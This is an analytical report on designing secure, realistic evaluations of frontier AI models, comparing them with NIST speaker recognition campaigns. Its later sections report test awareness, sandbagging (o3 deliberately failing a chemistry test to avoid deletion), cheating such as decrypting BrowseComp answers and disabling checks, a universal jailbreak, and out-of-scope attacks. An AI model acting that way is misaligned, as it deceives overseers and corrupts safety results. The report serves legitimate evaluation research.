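Companies with closed models won't hand over their weights so readily. Training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and anyone who stole the weights could use it without the developer's controls. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists model theft and accidental exposure among seven security risks of outside testing. Hurel and colleagues write that developers restrict access for fear of such risks and that evaluators lack the information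 they need. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other has reason to keep private. They argue that most work on outside access has focused on protecting the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. In one of their examples, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set. They withheld the fully hidden set because they could reach o3 only through OpenAI's servers.

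The usual compromise is for the company to promise not to log or reuse the prompts. Even a company acting in good faith can accidentally include them in a later training run.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The test relied on a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

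An enclave must also provide proof of what software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. Certificates from the manufacturer let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software it loads and signs the result, producing a report called an attestation. If anyone had changed the software to copy the prompts to an outside address, the fingerprint would be different.

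The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI systems, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using prompts from AILuminate's reserve. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with one Nvidia H100 processor for the model and an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's memory.

In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one party launches the enclave and pays for it. This lets that party switch the enclave off, but not look inside. Both parties then request an attestation and compare its fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to trust. Each request includes a fresh number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. If the parties need to fit their code together, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy prompts first.

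Once the attestation checks out, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts into the enclave over encrypted connections. Both also submit the code they want to run, and nothing runs until each has approved the other's. A company can black out any code it doesn't want to reveal, and a program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the model on the prompts, releases the results to the recipients the parties agreed on, and shuts down.

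In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either run.

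In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined tested the idea with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, but used only public stand-ins, the GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first to put real secrets from both sides into the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. They do not report how Gemini scored, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

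The pilot also did not implement the full design. Rewriting Google's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected and was not on the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

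Enclaves are meant to be safe because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to defeat them. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the data. Here, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested, the one party from whom the prompts had to stay hidden. It had little reason to look at them in a pilot with an older, lightweight model, but it would have more reason if the test decided whether it could release a new flagship. For a test like that, it would be better to use another company's cloud and have someone else verify the attestation.

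NIST's CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March, five months before Google's announcement. The two will use the same software, PySyft, to study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not commit any developer to a test.

### The limits of hidden tests

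Secure hardware can fail through ordinary mistakes in the software around it, even without a conspiracy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system that uses AI inside enclaves to process users' private messages. The firm found 28 problems, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. A single small pilot has had much less scrutiny. For most safety tests, an enclave would still be clearly better than sending the prompts in plain text, but evaluators would be wise never to upload some of their items anywhere.

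A harder objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check a hidden test for errors, and public tests have turned out to contain many. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. It recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also withdraws the recommendation, after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The auditors could find this out because they had access to the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions.

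FrontierMath shows what can happen when few people have that access. Epoch announced the test in November 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. For a year and a half, developers and journalists had quoted scores on a test with faults that almost nobody could notice. The discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* records that an outside reader did spot a nonsensical formula in one of the few problems Epoch had made public.

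Such errors are more worrying in a safety test, because a capable model that loses marks for correct answers looks less dangerous than it is. A secret answer key can still be checked, and Epoch did eventually find its own errors. An organizer could have a second team solve every item before the test and let reviewers under a confidentiality agreement inspect the key. It could also publish a random sample, which would show roughly how common the errors are, though it would then have to retire those items.

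Hidden items also lose their value with time. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes how builders of cyber tests have relied on dates to keep test material out of training data. The Cybench test took contest problems from 2022 to 2024, and another test used security flaws of which 73% became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Those dates offer no protection against a model trained in 2026. XBOW, a security company, commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until it released them. Even an item that never leaks can lose its value, because someone may publish the same discovery independently, or developers may train on so many similar problems that the item no longer requires new reasoning.

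The speaker evaluations dealt with ageing test data by retiring each round's data and releasing it for development. Frontier evaluators could do the same with many of their tests, and outsiders could then find the errors, though only after the scores had been used. Even late release may be too dangerous for questions about making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, so those tests would have to rely on private reviewers permanently.

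## Testing under conditions that differ from development

A system can score well on a test with hidden answers without doing the task the organizer intended. A recording of a phone call contains traces of the microphone and the line as well as the caller's voice. If target speakers always call from their own phones and impostors always call from other phones, a system can score well by recognising the phone. It will then fail when someone borrows a colleague's phone.

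NIST therefore built condition mismatch into its speaker evaluations, meaning that it tested systems under conditions different from those in which developers built them. In speaker recognition, mismatch can also arise within a trial, when the system learns a voice from one kind of recording and has to judge another kind.

### Recognising the phone instead of the voice

Speaker recognition researchers often summarise accuracy with the equal error rate. Raising a system's threshold for answering "true" produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. It is 0% for a perfect system and about 50% for random guessing. It does not measure whether a team chose a good threshold before the test.

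In the 1990s, telephone handsets had two main types of microphone, carbon-button and electret, which distort speech in different ways. Heck and Weintraub's *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* used an automatic detector to sort recordings from NIST's 1996 evaluation by microphone type. Their system learned each man's voice from two minutes of one phone call and was then tested on 30 seconds of another.

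| Phone used in the second call | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Same phone number | 6.0% |
| Different number, same type of microphone | 5.4% |
| Different number, different type of microphone | 25.9% |

Changing the phone line made almost no difference, but changing the type of microphone more than quadrupled the errors. Heck and Weintraub also looked for the impostor whose voice model was most similar to each target speaker's. That impostor had always used the same type of microphone as the target, so the system was partly grouping people by microphone type.

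Machines also lost more accuracy than human listeners when a speaker called from a different phone number. Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal, in *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech*, played three-second samples from the 1998 evaluation to 65 people and averaged the answers of about 16 listeners for each sample. When the target speaker used the same phone number in both calls, the listeners and the best machine tied at an equal error rate of 8%. When the numbers differed, both did worse, but the listeners' error rate was 40% lower than the machines'. Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal attribute the difference partly to the listeners' attention to speech habits such as pronunciation, word choice and laughter, which stay the same when the phone changes. Individual listeners were much less accurate than the averaged answers, so an ordinary person would not necessarily have beaten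 the software.

In 1998, NIST's main comparison still tested target speakers on calls from the same number as their training calls. *The 1999 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation, Using Summed Two-Channel Telephone Data* (Przybocki and Martin, 1999) explains that the main comparison in the next round required different phone lines. Impostors in that round never shared a phone line with the target, so a system that recognised only the line could have classified every same-number trial correctly. Most systems did far better on those trials than on the rest. The new main comparison removed this shortcut but included only electret microphones. NIST reported results for mismatched microphone types separately, so the hardest case did not affect the headline result.

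### From landlines to foreign-language video

NIST had been testing systems since 1999 on calls with both voices mixed together. In 2002 and 2003 it used calls from mobile phones instead of landlines, and the best results got worse, according to Przybocki and colleagues.

For the 2005 and 2006 rounds, some volunteers visited special rooms and talked on the phone while eight other microphones recorded them, including a lapel microphone, a courtroom microphone and one placed at a distance. All of them recorded the same words at the same moment, so only the equipment could explain a difference in accuracy. Gonzalez-Rodriguez reports that systems that had learned the voices from telephone speech had an equal error rate of about 2% on the telephone recordings and 4% to 8% on the others. The 2006 round had relatively few of these trials and one microphone was apparently faulty, so the gap is more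 reliable than the exact figures.

Language had a similar effect. In 2004, 225 of the 310 target speakers were fluent in English and one of Arabic, Mandarin, Russian or Spanish. The equal error rate was about 3% when a person spoke the same language in both recordings and 8% when the language changed. When the language stayed the same, the error rate hardly depended on which language it was.

Later NIST rounds added face-to-face interviews (2008), unusually loud or soft speech (2010) and background noise (2012). Through 2012, developers had large amounts of earlier evaluation data, mostly in English, that resembled much of the test. From 2016, NIST used languages and sources for which developers had much less data. The tests included phone calls in Cantonese and Tagalog in 2016 and in Tunisian Arabic in 2018 and 2019, and NIST added video soundtracks in 2018.

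Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems*, measured the effect of such a change on one modern system. They trained it on about 1.7 million recordings and tuned its scores on development data from 2018. Its equal error rate was 2.8% on the 2019 test, which resembled the development data, and 6.8% on the 2016 test. Its preset threshold also fitted the 2016 test worse. But the training data included material from the 2019 round, which may explain part of the gap.

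NIST's 2021 evaluation combined several mismatches between recordings. A system might have to learn a voice from a phone call in Cantonese and then find it in a video in English. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that leading systems did better when both recordings came from the same kind of source. Changing the language made little difference at the thresholds used for the official score. English was the easiest of the three languages, probably because developers had the most training data for it. Mandarin was the hardest, and NIST could not explain why.

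The 2024 round used Tunisian Arabic, French and English. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, reports separate results for matched and mismatched trials. These results come from a version of the system that the team improved after the evaluation.

| Training data | Same source | Different source | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data NIST allowed | 4.7% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
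| Additional data | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.6% |

In 2004 a change of language more than doubled the equal error rate, but here it raised the rate by about a tenth. The recordings and languages differ, so the overall error rates are not comparable, but the smaller gap suggests that systems have become much less dependent on language. Additional training data helped in every condition. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant gains from unrestricted data across the campaign.

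The 2024 data also show that good results on a familiar public test can be misleading. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) tested two models that had equal error rates of roughly 1% to 2% on VoxCeleb, a widely used collection of speech from online videos. Both had rates of about 8% on NIST's evaluation. They also tried ReDimNet, a recent design with the best published results on VoxCeleb. When they trained it on the data NIST allowed, its equal error rate was 14.3%, compared with 10.2% for the best model of an older design. Someone choosing a system for telephone calls based on VoxCeleb alone might have picked the wrong one.

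A system can also be fitted too closely to the particular conditions of NIST's test. Barahona and colleagues converted a large set of video recordings to telephone quality and trained a model on them. The model did well on NIST's test but worse than the other models on VoxCeleb. Adding the original recordings to its training data recovered much of the lost accuracy without harming its NIST result.

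These mismatches changed how engineers built the systems. Score normalisation corrects for equipment that raises or lowers scores. The system compares a recording with many other voices as well as the target's, and measures how far the target stands out. Heck and Weintraub took those other voices from the same type of microphone as the target's, which cut the equal error rate for different phone numbers from 20.0% to 12.7%. For channel compensation, engineers collect recordings of the same people on different equipment. Most of the differences between one person's recordings come from the equipment or the occasion, so the system can learn to subtract them. Domain adaptation starts with a system trained on plenty of familiar speech and adjusts it with a small sample of the new kind. Old remedies can stop working when the mismatch changes. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST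 SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) found score normalisation ineffective in 2024, though adjusting scores to the recording conditions reduced the effect of a change in source.

### The common-condition problem

Participants worked hardest on the trials that NIST emphasized. From 2004 to 2006, NIST grouped the core-test trials it considered of greatest interest into a "common condition". In 2006 these trials had English in both recordings. Przybocki and colleagues report that participants put the most effort into this condition and that some systems gave less weight to non-English speech. NIST encouraged this by supplying automatic transcripts only in English.

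Przybocki and colleagues show the effect in one fairly typical system from 2006. It was far more likely to confuse a target with an impostor when both spoke a language other than English than when both spoke English. They suspected that the system was recognising the language as much as the speaker. Two Arabic speakers, for example, might get a high score mainly because both spoke Arabic. If so, this was the earlier handset problem again, with language in place of the microphone. The system's threshold was also badly placed for trials without English.

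Requiring teams to process every trial couldn't make them work on the hard ones, but NIST later used the metric to do that. Its 2024 rules divided the audio trials into eight groups according to the speaker's gender, whether the source matched and whether the language matched. NIST then averaged the groups' detection costs, so that every group counted equally. This matters because the groups can differ greatly in size. The 2021 audio test had about 4.8 million impostor trials with women's voices and 0.4 million with men's. Pooling them would have made the false alarm rate depend almost entirely on the women's trials.

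Teams responded to the new formula. In Villalba and colleagues' 2024 entry, the group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built separate versions of its scoring stage for each gender, source and language. The group at Johns Hopkins adjusted its scores according to whether the source and language matched. This was a better use of their time than perfecting the English trials, but teams could still neglect conditions outside the formula, as they had previously neglected non-English speech.

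NIST also described the mismatches in advance and supplied development recordings of 20 people made under the same conditions. After adapting to those 20 people, Villalba and colleagues' official system, limited to the training data NIST allowed, had an equal error rate of 1.5% on them but 6.0% in the evaluation. The team knew that the 1.5% figure was too optimistic. It had also split the 20 people into two groups, adapted the system to one and tested it on the other, which gave a much more accurate forecast of 6.3%. Without such a sample, a developer has less to adapt to and no good way to predict the result. In 2014, Gonzalez-Rodriguez called adaptation to unknown conditions, with little or no development data, the field's biggest challenge.

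### What an organizer could vary for frontier models

The telephone affects how well a speaker recognition system performs, and the equivalent for a language model is largely the harness, or scaffolding, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, stores its notes and controls when it can try again. A model that can break into a computer network will fail the test if its harness cannot run commands. In that case, poor test conditions make a dangerous model look safe, whereas in speaker recognition they usually just make a system look less accurate than it is.

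An organizer could vary at least six factors:

| Factor | Conditions to compare | Why the result might change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, other major languages, languages with little training data | A model might refuse a request in English but answer it in another language |
| Tools and scaffolding | Plain chat, a standard agent program, a program built for the task | Long tasks may be impossible without the right tools or memory |
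| Number of attempts | One, ten or hundreds, with small and large computing budgets | An attacker can keep trying until something works |
| System prompt, the standing instructions given before a user's request | None, the developer's own, one written to discourage refusals | The same request may get a different response |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples | The released model, one trained not to refuse, one trained on the dangerous subject | Extra training can weaken safeguards or add skills |
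| Skill of the person eliciting the behaviour | A novice, a subject expert, an expert at getting around safeguards | A novice may miss abilities that an expert can bring out |

A model's chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets. If it completes an attack in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A report that gives only the 5% figure could make the attack seem impractical, even if 50 attempts cost less than paying an expert for an hour.

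Recent cyber tests show how much the budget and the harness can affect results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), results improved by up to 59%. They were still improving at the highest budget, so the best score was a lower bound on what the models could do. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed the record of a long session while keeping the details the model needed.

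The institute also had experts attack GPT-5.5's safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got around the safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept it in place throughout long tasks. A test with ordinary users typing requests into a chat window could have missed this jailbreak, so its results would support claims about casual misuse but not about misuse by a determined expert.

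OpenAI recommends matching the harness to the claim. An evaluator who wants to compare models should give them the same tasks, budget and harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably assemble. NIST makes a similar distinction in speaker recognition. Its required test limits all teams to the same training data, and an optional one lets them use any data they like.

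This is sensible advice, but OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. If a company has developed its models and harness together, its models may work better in that harness than a competitor's would. It would be like testing everyone's speaker recognition software on one company's telephone. An organizer could avoid the problem by running every model in several harnesses, including its developer's own, and publishing all the results.

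NIST's equal weighting of conditions would also be a mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a model gives no useful help with a weapon in seven conditions but gives complete instructions in the eighth. Its average score would be low, yet an attacker needs only the eighth condition. The organizer should publish the result for every condition and judge the danger by the worst result under conditions that a real attacker could plausibly create.

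Testing every combination of six factors with three settings each would take 729 tests, whereas the 2006 speaker evaluation had 15 test conditions. An organizer could instead begin with one standard setup and change one factor at a time, which takes 13 tests. The organizer would then need to add the combinations an attacker would be most likely to use, because factors can reinforce each other. For example, fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals without making it capable of a long attack, and a better harness might supply the missing capability.

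The organizer could publish the list of factors that will vary but keep some of the settings secret until the test. For example, it could announce that the test of harmful requests will include several languages without naming them. Developers would then have to prepare more broadly than if they knew the test would be in English and French, which would give them a reason to concentrate their safety training on those languages.

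It is less clear how to vary the conditions in alignment evaluations. OpenAI treats the effect of the harness on these evaluations as an open question, and notes that a harness for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour a model shows. A model that runs for three days with access to a company's files has opportunities for misconduct that a chatbot lacks. The test harness should therefore resemble the one in which people will use the model, which is not always the strongest one. Even then, the model may detect differences between the test and real use.

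The comparison with speaker recognition is weakest in the choice of test conditions. NIST drew on its sponsors' priorities and participants' suggestions. The sponsors could name telephones, rooms and languages that already existed, and NIST could collect recordings under those conditions. An organizer testing a frontier model has to guess who will misuse it, how much they will spend and what tools they will have. A model may also remain in use for years while other people build better harnesses for it. An organizer could partly make up for wrong guesses by retesting released models when better tools appear, and by adding conditions when real misuse reveals ones it missed.

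## Models that can recognise or game a test

In every campaign, NIST has assumed that the system under test does not react to being tested. A speaker recognition system gives a recording the same score in an evaluation as it would in a bank's call centre. Its developers might cheat, and NIST wrote its rules with them in mind, but the software could not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) identifies the same assumption behind AI benchmarks, that behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use.

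Frontier models may break this assumption. A language model receives a test as text, and the text can reveal that the model is being tested, for instance by describing an unlikely crisis at an unfamiliar company. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with web access or programming tools can also search for the answers, which no speaker recognition system could do.

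### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a session is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 746 past sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest closed model from each company beat its predecessors.

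The scores depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as more like real use than any other model's, so the choice of real sessions can change which model appears most aware. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

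Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, reports rates that vary widely between settings. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, ran the tests in the first three rows.

| Model and setting | Share of runs whose reasoning mentioned a test |
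|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, deception and sabotage tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests, slightly less effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same tests, same effort as the row above | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks based on real use | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, same coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Several models, the original coding sessions | 0.76% |

The last row covers real work by OpenAI's staff, so most of those mentions were presumably false alarms. Other studies find few mentions even in tests. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six downloadable models contained no sign of awareness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

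A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. An organizer that relied on the written reasoning would therefore have concluded that recognition was falling when it had risen.

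Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises a test in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from 2025 work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The team averaged the difference in activations between the two, then measured how far new prompts pushed the activations in that direction. In all six models, at least one layer separated test prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. However, this signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. It may also partly reflect style, since test questions are written differently from ordinary chat.

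### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An organizer can tolerate a model that recognises a test if this doesn't change the model's behaviour. The most direct way to check is to edit the model's reasoning and see what it does next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with OpenAI's o3 and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When the researchers removed reasoning about tests, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in two of its models and also found some increase in misbehaviour.

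Other findings show weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of downloadable models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. On OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning had shown awareness of being tested, so awareness stated in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

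Unspoken awareness of being tested might still explain some of it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a harmless coding habit, labelling data types, more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. One model still showed the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. A transcript that never mentions a test therefore can't rule out unspoken awareness, though the result does not show how common such awareness is, because the researchers trained the behaviour in.

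Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI had not established whether this was the case, and noted that in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside the scope of their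 tasks.

A low rate of misbehaviour is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI announced that, in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra often reasoned about grading or monitoring in this test, mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about the trap and still did worse, so awareness of being tested does not obviously explain Astra's better result. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests, concluding that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness and only three days of testing. In one of those tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

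When a model recognises a test, sometimes the right response is to report no result. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had clearly recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). NIST's speaker evaluations did not need a "no result" category. An organizer testing frontier models should define one beforehand, including how much awareness makes a test invalid, so that nobody can discard only the unwelcome results.

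### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary test.

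Apollo tried something similar with GPT-5.5, telling it that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the control runs. It may therefore have underperformed less than it would have if it had believed the threat. OpenAI later found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. This is evidence of ability rather than inclination, but it means that evaluators can't count on noticing when a model underperforms.

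Deliberate underperformance affects claims that a capability is absent much more than claims that it is present. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into that network, but if it fails, the organizer can conclude that it lacks the ability only by assuming that it tried. A score far below chance can occasionally expose sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets about 25 right, so a model that gets only five right probably knows many of the answers. A failed attempt to write working attack code gives no such clue. Without better evidence of effort, an organizer should report that the model did not show the capability under the stated conditions.

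### Cheating during the test

A model can also inflate its score by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice, which NIST's CAISI calls cheating. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives the solution away, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

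CAISI searched its old test logs for cases where models had looked up the answer or passed a test without doing the intended task. On hacking contest problems from Cybench, models had looked up walkthroughs and flags on the web, which led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models had found newer versions of the code that already contained the fix, or disabled the checks their own code had to pass. The highest rate, 4.8%, came from a test that required exploiting a particular security flaw, where a model instead crashed the server by overloading it.

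AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. It reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tests, with no clear trend towards more or less cheating in more capable models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Even a modest amount of cheating can distort a test's main result. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about six when METR stopped counting successes that human reviewers had identified as cheating.

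The best-known case of a model finding a test's answers involves BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 first searched for an answer in the normal way, then flagged the question's structure as odd and worked out which test it came from. The encrypted answers and the key were both online. According to The Decoder, the model wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers.

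Sequestered data would have prevented this because the answer key would not have been on the web. But a model with web access can still leak a hidden question by quoting it in a search, which gives it to the search company. The answer may also be on a public page that the question writer never saw. And a model may attack the system where the organizer keeps the answer key. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. Organizers who test such models have to keep the answers out of reach of the model as well as its developer.

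### Remedies and the custody of data and models

Offline test environments work best with secret data. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, and lets models in cyber tests install software but visit only approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The risk of full internet access became clear in July 2026, when AISI tested agents on the open internet with some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

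An offline test is less realistic because a real attacker would use the web, and the missing connection may give the model another clue that it is being tested. Working offline also doesn't hide the questions from a closed model's developer, who still receives every prompt.

Transcript review is the main defence against cheating, because models' own accounts of it are unreliable. In AISI's tests, models asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind all its published capability results. CAISI uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs for people to check, and found that these reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solutions.

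That last step conflicts with keeping strict control of the data. If the reviewer is another company's closed model, the organizer sends that company both the questions and the answers. The organizer can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though the review may be less accurate. Publishing transcripts would let outsiders check for cheating but would expose the test items, so CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample and keeping the rest hidden.

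Developers may also want to keep parts of the transcripts private, especially the model's full reasoning. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. But Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's instead. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An organizer should make this access a condition of taking part, as NIST did with the workshop talk.

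Tests drawn from real use are harder to recognise. OpenAI built a simulation from 54,218 coding tasks in its staff's past work. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write the rest while another model imitated the tools. A judge model then had to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. It chose Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. An organizer might not need to copy every detail of a workplace, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in downloadable models, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

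The developer being tested usually owns the records of real use, so an outside organizer would have to get its test from that developer and could not keep it secret from them. The organizer could instead pay programmers and office workers to record their own tasks, as NIST paid volunteers to make phone calls. It would need a great many recorded tasks, because ordinary work seldom leads a model to misbehave seriously. OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 serious cases for Astra in the whole set.

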